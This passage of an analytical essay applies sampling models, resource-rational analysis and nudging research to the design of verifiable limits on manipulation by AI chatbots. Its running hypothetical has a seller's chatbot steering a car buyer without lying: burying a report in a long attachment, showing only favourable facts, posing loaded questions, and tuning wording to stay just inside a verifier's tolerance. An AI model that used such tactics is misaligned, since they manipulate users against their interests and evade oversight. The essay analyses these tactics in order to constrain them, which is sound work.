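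In real conversations, nobody knows the exact strength of each message. Augenblick and colleagues use a test that doesn't require knowing it. For an ideal observer, the average squared change in belief must equal the average fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p × (1 − p). Before the mechanic's original test, the buyer's belief of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. Afterwards, her uncertainty averages 0.122, a fall of 0.038. The average squared change in her belief, from 20% to either 43% or 3%, is also 0.038.

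If beliefs move more than this, people are overreacting. Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to more than 5 million transactions in sports betting and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news revealed little, and too little when the outcome was near. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, but they show the same pattern as the laboratory results, which suggests that high stakes don't remove the error.

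The same test could help check conversations with a chatbot. Moore and colleagues observed early swings in belief that later partly reversed. Such swings would add more to the squared changes than they would subtract from uncertainty. A verifier could detect them from reported beliefs alone, but only across many conversations, and the test would not show which message caused them.

### Advice from an AI

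Two experiments from 2026 studied how people update their beliefs when the evidence comes from an AI. In one, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026; DGP stands for data-generating process), 377 people each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. About half the participants also learned how accurate the AI was.

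The table shows the results when the AI's verdict was "over". The Bayesian column uses the AI's true rates, which make an "over" verdict 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21. It is calculated as if the verdict were independent of what the participant saw in the photograph.

| Belief before the advice | Average belief after it | Bayes' rule | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
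| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 29% |
| About 45% | About 53% | 69% | 54% |
| About 95% | Almost unchanged | 98% | Unchanged |

People changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a view they seemed sure of, whereas an ideal observer would change little in that situation. In 79% of all cases, people didn't change their beliefs at all. This pattern was almost the same when they knew how accurate the AI was.

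The best-fitting model is a version of inertial updating. If a person's belief already agrees with the advice, she keeps it. Otherwise she moves part of the way to a threshold that counts as agreeing. For the verdict "over", the fitted rule for a belief below 68% is

new belief = 0.59 × old belief + 0.41 × 0.68

Kovach and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that sets the threshold at 50%, a rule that always moves people towards a fixed belief, and a flexible variant of Bayes' rule that can overweight or underweight the prior and the evidence. On data held back from the fitting, the best-performing model had an average squared error of 0.0330, compared with 0.0402 for the Bayesian variant. The result is less clear for individuals. When all four models were compared, that model gave the best fit for 32.4% of participants and the Bayesian variant for 32.1%.

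None of the models was based on sampling, but the data are still relevant to it. If people gave extreme first answers because they had drawn few mental samples, and then drew new ones for the second answer, their extreme beliefs should have drifted back towards the middle even when the AI agreed with them, but those beliefs hardly moved. A person who draws new samples only after a contradiction would behave much more like these participants, so the rule from Bonawitz and colleagues would be a natural one to test next.

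Large movements after a contradiction may also be more sensible than they look in the table. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, yet one in seven was 96% or higher. Someone with so little reason to be certain should take disagreement as a sign that she misjudged the photograph. The Bayesian column, however, is calculated as if her first answer were a sound starting point.

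### Trust that carries over

People also form beliefs about the AI itself. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying orders. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

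To calculate how much each person should have changed her belief, Biswas and colleagues first asked what she would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. From her replies, they inferred how many past answers her initial belief was worth. If she starts at 60% and that belief is worth ten answers, one correct answer should raise it by 0.4 / 11, or 3.6 percentage points. People changed their beliefs by about half as much as they should have by this calculation. The true shortfall may be smaller, because errors in people's predictions of their own beliefs would also make the measured response look weaker.

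Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same and bad grammar is some evidence of a poor system. An ideal observer who didn't know how the tasks were related could also carry over part of her belief.

Biswas and colleagues mention drawing few samples as one possible reason for the small updates, but like Kovach and colleagues they didn't fit a sampling-based model. They do show that beliefs about the assistant affect behaviour, because people let it answer more often when they thought it was accurate. This matters for a limit on manipulation, because the effect of a message then depends on the trust the system has already earned, possibly in an unrelated task. For example, a chatbot that has just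 corrected the buyer's grammar may have more influence on what she believes about the gearbox.

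## When a bias is a good use of limited thought

How much the motorway message influences the car buyer depends on how many mental samples she draws. The sampling models don't predict that number, so researchers have to infer it from her answers. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a method intended to derive it from how much a good answer is worth to her and how much time and effort thinking takes. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent AI safety proposals have taken up the idea because it is hard to align an AI system with people whose cognitive abilities are limited.

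### Payoff minus the cost of thinking

The method looks for the mental procedure with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the expected cost of running it. If H is the set of procedures that a human brain can run, the best one is

h* = the procedure h in H that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here u is how much the result (a decision, a judgment or a change in belief) is worth to the person, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The cost covers the time and attention the procedure uses, valued at what she could have done with them instead. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) uses the same difference to score any procedure.

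Solving this problem in her head would use up the thought the buyer is trying to save. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most situations, and that she runs one of those instead. They don't expect these procedures to be perfect, because evolution and learning have limits too.

A researcher who applies the method goes through five steps.

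1. Describe the problem that the person has to solve, and its ideal solution. For beliefs, this is usually Bayes' rule.
2. Assume a set of procedures that the mind might use to approximate the solution, along with their costs and the value of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the procedure in the set that makes the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the description of the problem or the assumed procedures and costs, and repeat. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still behave differently.

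This method produced the model of anchoring as a sensible early stop. It also fits an older idea, satisficing, which is the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second without looking at the rest, because its lowest payoff is $5.50. They might miss a better gamble, but economists have shown that satisficing is the best strategy for some problems in which information is costly.

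### One sample may be enough

In 2014, the cognitive scientists Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum worked out how many mental samples someone should draw when time spent on one decision is lost to the next. An invented example shows the reasoning. A dealer at a car auction predicts whether each car will sell at a profit, and gains only when she is right. The chance of a profit differs from car to car, with all values from 0 to 100% equally common. She imagines selling the car k times, where k is an odd number, and goes with the majority. Across all the cars, the share of her predictions that are right is

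3/4 − 1 / (4 × (k + 2))

Suppose each sample takes one second. The last two columns of the table show how many correct predictions she makes in an hour if acting on each prediction takes another 10 or 100 seconds.

| Samples | Right predictions | Per hour, 10 seconds to act | Per hour, 100 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 218 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 | 24.5 |
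| 5 | 71% | 171 | 24.5 |
| 99 | 75% | 25 | 13.5 |

Even with unlimited thought she would be right only 75% of the time, because the sales themselves are uncertain. Her first sample takes her two thirds of the way from a guess to that ceiling, and each later one adds little. In this example, one sample is best whenever acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. (Lieder and Griffiths give a different range in their summary of Vul and colleagues, with one sample best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action.)

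A dealer who draws one sample will look irrational in an experiment. If a car has a 70% chance of selling at a profit, she predicts a profit 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. She would be right 70% of the time if she always predicted a profit. Psychologists call her behaviour probability matching and have observed it in people and other animals. The analysis predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake, and in experiments they gradually shift from matching to always choosing the better option as the payments grow.

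However, the best number of samples rises slowly with the stakes. If the value of the time spent sampling is subtracted from the reward, going from k samples to k + 2 is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than 4 × (k + 2) × (k + 4) times as much as the time one sample takes. The dealer should draw one sample if this ratio is between 6 and 60, and three if it is between 60 and 140. Drawing 27 samples is justified only if the ratio exceeds 3,132.

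The car buyer needed 26 samples before the motorway message moved her belief by less than five percentage points. Her samples were of a different kind, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a sensible person will keep thinking until the message has little effect only if being right is worth thousands of times more to her than a moment's thought. That may be true when she is buying a car, but it is rarely true of a claim about a distant election, where a voter loses almost nothing by being mistaken. If people are resource-rational, then, messages without evidence should move them most on questions where they have little to lose personally, even if the mistakes add up to a large loss for society.

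### Why the worst case comes to mind

People often consider only a few possible outcomes, usually the best and the worst, which can lead them to fear flying or buy lottery tickets. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that focusing on extremes may still be a good use of a few samples, since extreme outcomes matter most to a decision and a small sample would otherwise usually miss them.

Suppose the buyer's car has a 1% chance of needing a £5,000 repair, so the expected cost is £50. The dealer offers to cover the repair for £25, which is a good deal. If she imagines five futures in proportion to their probabilities, there is a 95% chance that none of them includes the repair. If none does, she concludes that the cover is worthless and turns it down.

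Now suppose the repair comes to mind half the time, 50 times as often as it should. She allows for this by counting each imagined repair as £100 instead of £5,000. Her estimate still averages £50, but its typical error falls from £222 to £22, and she accepts the offer 81% of the time. She also does slightly better if the dealer asks £80, which is too much. She accepts that offer only 3% of the time, compared with 5% if she samples in proportion. (The numbers are invented.)

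However, she has to know how much to correct for imagining breakdowns too often. If she counts each imagined repair at the full £200, her estimate averages £100 and she will often overpay. A message could exploit this without suggesting that breakdowns are common. The motorway and the children in the back make the breakdown worse, and under this model worse outcomes come to mind more often. If she corrects too little, drawing more samples won't remove the error, whereas the influence of a starting point in MCMC fades as she keeps thinking.

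### Thinking as a series of choices

The dealer settled on a number of samples in advance. People can also decide after each thought whether to go on, and what to think about next. Computer scientists describe this kind of problem with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. A metalevel Markov decision process applies the same mathematics to thinking. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, define it by four components:

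- the states, which are the beliefs a person might hold
- the actions, which are the thinking steps she could take, plus a special action that ends her deliberation
- the transitions, which specify how each step changes her beliefs
- the rewards, which are negative for every thinking step and, when she stops, equal the expected value of the option she then chooses.

Suppose the buyer would be £1,000 better off with the car if the gearbox is sound and £2,000 worse off if it is faulty. Her prior probability of a fault is 20%, so buying the car is worth 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £2,000 = £400 on average. The mechanic's test result is in a long technical report in her inbox. There is a 42% chance that the result is positive. Her belief in a fault would then rise to 43% and the car would be worth −£286 to her, so she would not buy it and would neither gain nor lose anything. There is a 58% chance that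 the result is negative, which would make the car worth £897. If she reads the report before deciding, she can therefore expect 0.58 × £897 = £520, or £120 more than if she buys straight away. She should read it if avoiding the effort is worth less than £120 to her. Otherwise she should buy the car without reading it.

The best sequence of steps is hard to find when there are many possible steps, because the value of each step depends on which steps follow. Callaway and colleagues therefore assume that people judge each step as if they had to decide immediately after it. Earlier research found that this shortcut explains people's behaviour in a simple choice task nearly as well as the exact solution.

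### A nudge as a change in the cost of thinking

A nudge changes what people choose by changing how the choice is presented, without removing options or altering incentives. The best-known example is automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). Callaway and colleagues treat a nudge as a change to the metalevel problem of deciding which thinking steps to take, such as making one step take less effort than another.

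The seller's chatbot could nudge the buyer in this way. If it sends the mechanic's report as a 90-page attachment that would take more than £120 worth of effort to read, she buys the car every time. If it puts the result in the first line of its message, there is a 42% chance that she walks away. The chatbot says nothing false in either case. When she buys without reading, her belief is still 20%, so a rule based only on changes in her belief would not detect a problem. A rule based on an ideal observer would not detect one either, because someone who could think without effort would read all 90 pages.

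Callaway and colleagues give four steps for finding the best nudge.

1. Model the person's decision as a metalevel Markov decision process.
2. Specify the changes that the designer is able to make to it.
3. Write the designer's goal as a formula that scores the person's resulting behaviour.
4. Search for the change with the highest score.

The third step determines whom the nudge serves. One of the goals they write down is to make the person choose a particular option, a:

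score = the average of P(she chooses a | her beliefs when she stops thinking)

Callaway and colleagues give recycling and registering as an organ donor as examples of a, but the formula applies equally well if a is an overpriced car. They explain that when the designer can only reduce the effort that steps of thinking take, the search will generally make it easy to learn whatever favours a or counts against the alternatives. Two other goals serve the person herself by maximising either the expected value of her choice or that value minus the effort of her thinking. They say their method works with any of the three goals, though their experiment tested only the last.

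In that experiment, 150 people chose repeatedly among six gambles, whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from a hundred. Participants could see how many balls there were of each of three colours, but revealing each payoff took one to four clicks, and every click cost a point. In half the rounds, an algorithm that knew all the payoffs decided how to distribute six points of discounts on revealing them. In the other half, the computer took two points off the cost of revealing each of three randomly chosen payoffs.

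| Average points per round | Random discounts | Optimised discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen gamble | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Cost of clicking | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Net earnings | 81.6 | 89.7 |

People chose better gambles and paid less to find them. The budget was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from where the discounts were placed. But the algorithm knew the payoffs, so a discount also hinted at where to look. The researchers hid this from participants by also varying the number of clicks at random. They acknowledge that their model leaves out what people infer when they can guess the designer's goal. For example, a buyer who knows that the chatbot works for the seller might wonder why the report is so long.

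### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

In *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), the same three researchers applied the framework to familiar kinds of nudge. Players chose one of several baskets that held different quantities of a few prizes. They could see how many points each prize was worth in that round, but had to pay to reveal the quantities. Cherep, Maes and Singh describe the rules in detail in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025). Their *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) compares the human results with those of AI agents playing the same game. The table shows the human results.

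| Nudge | What the game did | How people responded | Points with the nudge (without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Offered the basket with the most prizes before play began | 88% chose it, against 51% when the game made no offer | 175 (161) |
| Early suggestion | Recommended a random basket at the start and revealed its largest quantity for free | 35% chose it | 171 (171) |
| Late suggestion | Recommended an extra basket after the player had picked one, again revealing its largest quantity | 25% chose it | 174 (171) |
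| Highlighting | Cut the cost of revealing one prize's quantities from three points to one | When it was the most valuable prize, 94% of first reveals were of that prize, and otherwise 57% | 175 (168) |

According to the 2023 paper, the resource-rational models accounted for the effects of all three kinds of nudge. Accepting the default was sensible because the basket with the most prizes was usually a good one, and taking it let the player skip every reveal. The suggested baskets were no better than the others, but people chose them more often than the 17% expected from picking one of the six at random, without earning less. The suggestions did provide some evidence, however, because they included a true and favorable fact about the basket. They had less effect once a player had already found a basket she liked, as we would expect if people stop looking when further search isn't worthwhile.

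The highlighting result shows that making a thinking step easier can change what people look at first. The game highlighted a prize at random, so the discount on looking at it didn't indicate which prize mattered. Yet more than half the time, people looked first at a prize that wasn't the most valuable, because of the discount. A chatbot would do the equivalent if it answered one question in a sentence and another with a link.

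In a last experiment, the game revealed six quantities for free at the start of each round. People earned 163 points when the game chose all six at random, and 170 when it chose three at random and then the three most extreme of the rest. They earned 175 when the resource-rational model selected the second three instead of the game choosing the most extreme.

The AI agents make poor substitutes for people in such tests. GPT-4o and several other older language models accepted every default. At their standard settings, stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 weren't clearly different from people, but when they reasoned for longer, they accepted the default less often. A developer who checked a limit on manipulation with a language model instead of users could therefore overestimate or underestimate a nudge's effect, depending on how long the model reasoned.

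### For or against the person

The same mathematics can help people think for themselves. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* uses metalevel Markov decision processes to discover good planning strategies, which people can then learn. A seller can use the same model of the person by replacing only the goal.

Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well and still be nudged, and that this creates a distinct worry about manipulation, since designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, the buyer who skips the 90-page report makes the right decision, given the effort of reading it. A definition of manipulation that requires the system to bypass her rational deliberation wouldn't cover her case.

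A limit could instead compare the goals directly. In the buyer's example, the attachment gives the seller a certain sale and the buyer an expected £400. Putting the result in the first line gives the seller a 58% chance of a sale and the buyer an expected £520, less the small effort of reading a line. For example, a rule might require the chatbot to send a message that leaves the buyer within £20 of the best she could expect from any message it could send. The attachment would break that rule even though it leaves her belief unchanged. To apply the rule, the verifier would have to know what a sound gearbox is worth to her and how much she minds reading.

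Some psychologists reject this explanation of nudging. *Nudges for Thinkers* describes people as active agents who think about what a nudge means, and objects to the common picture of them as lazy, short of mental capacity and mostly unaware of why they act. The Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article—wink, wink, nudge, nudge* explains that, on this view, a nudge works when the designer and the chooser see the situation alike and want the same thing. For example, a shopkeeper can steer customers towards healthy food if they agree on what is healthy and the customers care about eating well.

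If that is right, the seller's nudge should be weaker than the metalevel model predicts, because the buyer doesn't share his goal. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the resource-rational buyer does weigh the effort of reading against what she could learn. But she doesn't consider what the chatbot is meant to achieve. The basket experiments can't show how much difference that would make, because the players had little reason to think the game was designed to work against them.

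### A method or a claim about people

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepts resource-rational analysis as a research method, but objects that they sometimes slip into claiming that people really are resource-rational. He uses running as an example. Healthy adults sprint 60 metres and jog 1,000, so they clearly adapt to their own limits, but this doesn't show that anyone jogs at the optimal pace.

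Rahnev argues that resource-rational analysis can't show that people are near-rational. Researchers can adjust their assumptions until behaviour looks rational. Laboratory tasks are about the simplest that people face, so near-rational behaviour in them wouldn't show that people are near-rational elsewhere, and people are regularly suboptimal even at these tasks. Finding the optimal procedure would also require a description of every environment that a person and her ancestors had experienced.

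Lieder and Griffiths largely agree. They say they assume optimality to narrow down the endless list of mechanisms that could explain a behaviour, not to prove that people are rational. In their view, a successful model shows that the assumption is useful, but not that it is true.

That answer is good enough for psychology, where a model's failure can reveal a limit nobody had noticed, but a verifier needs the predictions to be right. In research that Lieder and Griffiths review, people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, yet their thinking steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. If a nudge works by making one step quicker or easier, a model that predicts the wrong step nearly half the time may badly misjudge the nudge's effect, even though people do almost as well as the optimal strategy would.

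### Choosing the costs afterwards

Rahnev's point about adjustable assumptions is the most serious one for a limit on manipulation. In the auction example, a dealer who draws one sample is behaving optimally if a right answer is worth 30 times the cost of a sample, and one who draws five is behaving optimally if it is worth 200 times the cost. Nobody can observe the cost of a sample, so a researcher who has seen only the dealer's choices can always find a cost that makes her look rational.

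This problem arises in practice with explanations of the conjunction fallacy. In another commentary, Adam Sanborn, Jianqiao Zhu, Jake Spicer and Nick Chater list three. People may average the probabilities of the parts, which works better when the probabilities are noisy. They may follow the rules of quantum probability, which simplifies mental representation. Or they may draw few samples, which saves time. Each explanation attributes the fallacy to good use of a different limited resource, so showing that a bias is resource-rational can't settle which explanation is correct. Sanborn and his colleagues favour sampling, and recommend experiments for which the theories predict different results.

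Other commentators, Davis and Marcus, point to everyday failures of memory and judgment that seem to serve no purpose. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a procedure only has to do well on average across the situations it is adapted to. Human memory may be bad at ten-digit numbers, for example, because it evolved to help people find their way and deal with each other. This reply is plausible, but it lets researchers choose the environment as well as the penalties on computation, which makes the theory harder to refute.

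In response to the charge that researchers can invent cognitive limits, Lieder and Griffiths say that their method requires researchers to support any limit they assume with evidence or to test it. They agree that the field needs a more principled way to identify such limits. They think it plausible that researchers leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, though they say they have seen no sign of it.

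Explaining a bias as a good use of limited thought is convincing when researchers set the penalty for thinking before they look at the behaviour. Callaway and colleagues charged a set price for every click, so they couldn't adjust it afterwards to fit the choices. The experiment on bus departures fined people for slow answers, and anchoring changed in the predicted direction. The evidence is weaker when researchers estimate the penalty separately for each experiment, as Lieder mostly did for anchoring.

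In a conversation with a chatbot, the effort of thinking has no listed price. Callaway and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a designer would have to infer the whole model of a person's thinking from her behaviour. A verifier could try to put a price on a buyer's mental effort in one task and use it to predict her behaviour in another. If she leaves a report unread when reading it would be worth £120 to her, she presumably values avoiding the effort at more than that, and the verifier can check whether she also skips a similar report worth £100. The verifier would have to estimate this price for each person, since Lieder and Griffiths expect it to vary with age, practice and mental illness. They also mention exhaustion, so an estimate from the morning might not hold for the same buyer late at night.

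## Which belief to protect and what to compare it with

Even if a verifier knew exactly how the car buyer thinks and how much she minds the effort, whoever wrote the limit would still have to decide which belief it protects and which reference belief to compare it with. In the two-hypothesis example, with five mental samples, the motorway message raised the buyer's average judged probability of a faulty gearbox from 20% to 45%. But she gives one answer at a time and never states an average, and the 20% may not exist as a number anywhere in her mind.

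### What counts as her belief

In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard explains why many philosophers doubt that people store probabilities. If a room may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink or a stove, there are 32 possible combinations and 80 conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a sink if there is a stove. With 40 kinds of object, there are over a trillion combinations. Icard proposes that the mind stores a compact model that generates examples, and that a person's probability for an event is the model's tendency to generate it. Similarly, a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 7, though that probability isn't recorded anywhere in the wheel.

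In the two-hypothesis example, this tendency is 20% over a long run of samples, whatever the chatbot mentions first. A limit could protect that tendency, the buyer's average judgment, or her answer on a single occasion. The table shows all three for a buyer who draws five samples.

| What counts as the belief | No message | After the motorway message |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying tendency | 20% | 20% |
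| Average judgment | 20% | 45% |
| Single answer of 0% | 47% of the time | Never |
| Single answer of 20% | 25% of the time | 33% of the time |
| Single answer of 40% or more | 28% of the time | 67% of the time |

Suppose a message must leave her belief within five percentage points of 20%. The motorway message satisfies this rule if her belief is the underlying tendency, and breaks it if her belief is the average judgment. The rule makes little sense for single answers. With five samples she can only answer 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so her answer falls outside the permitted range three times in four even before she gets a message. After the motorway message, her answer falls within the range slightly more often, so the message would count as an improvement under the rule.

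A lie can also satisfy a limit on changes in someone's average judgment even though it changes her underlying belief by more than the limit allows. In the Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues, the average judgment of someone who draws one sample and has a prior of β = 1 shifts only a third as far as her underlying belief. A lie that raised her underlying belief by 14 points, from 20% to 34%, would raise her average judgment from 40% to just under 45%, which is within a five-point limit.

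Icard's proposal leaves some choice about which belief to protect, because a tendency to sample can change from moment to moment. The buyer is far more likely to have "faulty" in mind just after the motorway message than a few samples later. Icard discusses a similar puzzle about the theory that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than they should. Lieder and two co-authors estimated that if disasters came to mind only as often as they happen, someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples for an even chance of imagining one. With their weighting, a single sample is almost sure to include a disaster. Icard asks, "Overweighted with respect to what?" If a belief is a tendency to sample, there may be no truer belief that the weighting distorts.

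Icard suggests accepting the consequence. A hiker who jumps at a snake is treating it as dangerous, even if she would call it harmless on reflection, and the tendency that guides her action can reasonably be called her belief. On this view, a vivid message can change what someone believes, not just what she says. But Icard doesn't count everything that comes to mind as belief. If the hiker keeps imagining the snake reciting Shakespeare, that doesn't count, because it won't affect what she does.

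One of Icard's decision rules makes the link to action exact. Under it, a person adds up the payoff of each option over her samples and takes the option with the highest total. As before, the buyer gains £1,000 from a car with a sound gearbox and loses £2,000 on one with a faulty gearbox. With five samples, she walks away if two or more of them are faulty. The motorway message therefore raises the chance that she walks away from 28% to 67%, without changing her long-run tendency to imagine a faulty gearbox.

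For most limits, the average judgment is the best of the three. It reflects influence that works through the starting point, and it doesn't fluctuate by chance as single answers do. It may also be closer to what a person knows. Icard describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people estimated the same quantity twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the guesses themselves, especially when they were three weeks apart. But the buyer acts on a single occasion, so a careful limit would also cap the change in the chance that she walks away.

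### Three rules

B(x, m, N) is the average judgment of a person with background x who receives message m and draws N samples. The claim in question is h, and the tolerance τ is five percentage points here. The three made-up rules below each use a different reference belief.

**Ideal posterior:** |B(x, m, N) − P(h | x, e)| ≤ τ

**Neutral presentation:** |B(x, m, N) − B(x, m₀, N)| ≤ τ

**More time:** |B(x, m, N) − B(x, m, 4N)| ≤ τ

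In the ideal-posterior rule, e is the evidence in the message, and P(h | x, e) is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone with her prior. The neutral-presentation rule allows for her limited time by comparing her belief with the one she would form after m₀, a plain question with any relevant documents, unedited. The more-time rule compares her belief with the one she would form after the same message and four times as much thought (the number four is arbitrary). This rule is appealing because the standard is her own considered view. Icard mentions the statistician I. J. Good's related distinction between the probabilities that people's untutored behaviour reveals and those they reach after mature judgment and an effort to be consistent.

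The motorway message breaks all three rules. It moves the buyer's belief to 45%, whereas the ideal posterior is 20%, a plain question would leave her at 20%, and more time would bring her down to 26%. Four less obvious messages are a better test of the rules.

- **A reminder.** The buyer once knew that one in five cars of this model has gearbox trouble, but she has forgotten, and the gearbox doesn't cross her mind. The chatbot reminds her, and her estimate goes from zero to 20%.
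- **An unlikely instance.** The car makes a grinding noise, with the seven possible causes from the earlier example. The chatbot asks how likely it is that the cause is "a cracked casing or any other gearbox fault".
- **Favourable facts only.** The chatbot has two short documents. One halves the odds of a fault and the other triples them. It shows her only the first.
- **A fair summary.** The mechanic's report is 90 pages long, and the buyer won't read it. The chatbot tells her in one line that the test was positive.

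The table assumes that she draws five samples and, in the last two cases, that she correctly weighs whatever she reads.

| Message | Her belief | Ideal posterior | Neutral presentation | More time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Unlikely instance | 45% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Favourable facts only | 11% | 11% | 27% | 11% |
| Fair summary | 43% | 43% | 20% | 43% |

A good rule should allow the reminder and the summary, because they help her, and forbid the other two messages, because they mislead her.

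### What each rule gets wrong

The neutral-presentation rule forbids the selected facts, which leave the buyer's belief 16 points lower than both documents would. But it also forbids the reminder and the summary, because its standard is what she would believe without help. The reminder is a hard case for any ban on influence without evidence, because it gives no information to an ideal observer, who never forgets, but a forgetful buyer needs it.

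It's hard to say what a better neutral presentation would be. Even a seemingly fair question, such as "Is the gearbox faulty or sound?", can change the buyer's judgment. If she then starts from each possibility half the time, her average judgment is 30%, ten points higher than if nobody had mentioned either. If we used this question as the baseline, saying nothing would break the rule.

The lack of a perfectly neutral presentation is no reason to permit every presentation. Some defenders of nudges argue that since every presentation pushes people somewhere, choosing the push deliberately isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car and uses this as cover to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Jones is still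 at fault for aiming the bump. The reply is convincing about Jones, but it doesn't help a verifier choose the baseline.

The more-time rule allows both helpful messages, but it also allows the selected facts, because the buyer can't learn what was in one document by thinking longer about the other. The rule is more likely to prohibit influences that wear off, such as a starting point, than those that last. If she has lost a hypothesis, as can happen in a particle filter, or if dread keeps making her think of breakdowns, her belief may be just as wrong after four times as much thought. Her judgment would then satisfy the rule because the influence lasted.

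The ideal-posterior rule also allows the selected facts, since e includes only the evidence in the message. If we extended e to everything relevant that the system knows, the ideal posterior would be 27%, and the rule would forbid the selection. It would also forbid silence, which leaves her belief at 20%. Forbidding silence may be right for an adviser she has hired to assess the car, but it is too demanding for a chatbot she has asked to correct her grammar.

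People with little time to think often miss the ideal posterior even when nobody is influencing them. For example, the Bayesian sampler's pull towards 50% can raise the buyer's average estimate to 18% when her underlying probability is 5%. A chatbot that only greeted her would then break the rule, because her estimate would still be 13 points from the ideal posterior.

The question about the cracked casing satisfies all three rules. It lowers her judgment by 4.8 points, just inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of four points, the ideal-posterior and neutral-presentation rules would forbid it, but the more-time rule would still allow it. But a seller who knew the tolerance could look for wording that stays just inside it, and then do the same for the engine, the brakes and the clutch.

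### Measuring against silence

Several of these mistakes disappear if we ask whether the message leaves her further from the ideal posterior than silence would. Let P* be the ideal posterior given everything relevant that the system knows, and let B(x, ∅, N) be her judgment if the system says nothing. A fourth made-up rule is

|B(x, m, N) − P*| ≤ |B(x, ∅, N) − P*| + τ

This rule allows the reminder, the summary, silence and "good morning". It forbids the motorway message, and it forbids the selected facts, which leave her 16 points from P* when silence would leave her 7 points away. It still fails to forbid the question about the cracked casing.

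The rule's main weakness is that it gives a system more freedom with people who are more mistaken. If the buyer's belief would otherwise be 30 points too low, a message could leave it as much as 35 points too high. For someone with a settled false belief about an election, the permitted range could be very wide. A stricter version could also forbid messages that move her belief past P* by more than the tolerance, but it would then ban a clumsy warning that overshoots and still leaves her closer to the right answer.

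A rule of this kind also permits a system to move someone to a well-supported belief by any method that works. Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, describes members of a political party who refuse to believe their leader is guilty, even though the guilt has been proven. A public relations manager uses images that make the leader look unsympathetic and suspicious, and the members come to believe in the guilt. The evidence doesn't change their minds, since the same images would have worked without it. Grundmann argues that they can still gain knowledge this way if the manager is well informed, means well and reliably steers people towards the truth. Someone who disagrees is objecting to the method, so a rule that restricts only the resulting belief will not satisfy them.

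### Is it manipulation to exploit a good shortcut?

According to resource-rational theories, many of the shortcuts that these messages exploit are sensible. A seller might offer this as a defence:

1. A buyer who relies on a few samples, or skips a report that isn't worth the effort, is reasoning well given her limits.
2. A message that works through good reasoning neither bypasses nor undermines her reason.
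3. Manipulation always bypasses or undermines reason.
4. Therefore, a message that works through such a shortcut isn't manipulation.

The first claim is that she is reasoning well. Parmer gives two conditions for reasoning well with a shortcut. The shortcut must be a good rule for the situation, and the person must be able to set it aside when she sees reason to. He argues that a rule can't be good for someone who can't use it, so reasoning well can't require weighing everything relevant. Simple rules can also work very well. When an option has many features that tend to go together, counting the good and bad ones with equal weight can predict its quality better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method. Accepting a default is often wise if an expert chose it.

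The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), arguing that well-designed nudges give people reasons. A default, for instance, can be an implicit recommendation. Grundmann replies that most shortcuts respond to cues instead of reasons. He says that how easily examples of something come to mind implies nothing about how common it is. He adds that the effects are too strong and persistent to be responses to advice. Organ donation rates depend heavily on the default, although politicians and doctors have openly urged people to donate for years. In a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, people who compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer agreed with it 37% of the time. Grundmann admits that his conclusion is tentative and the question needs more experiments.

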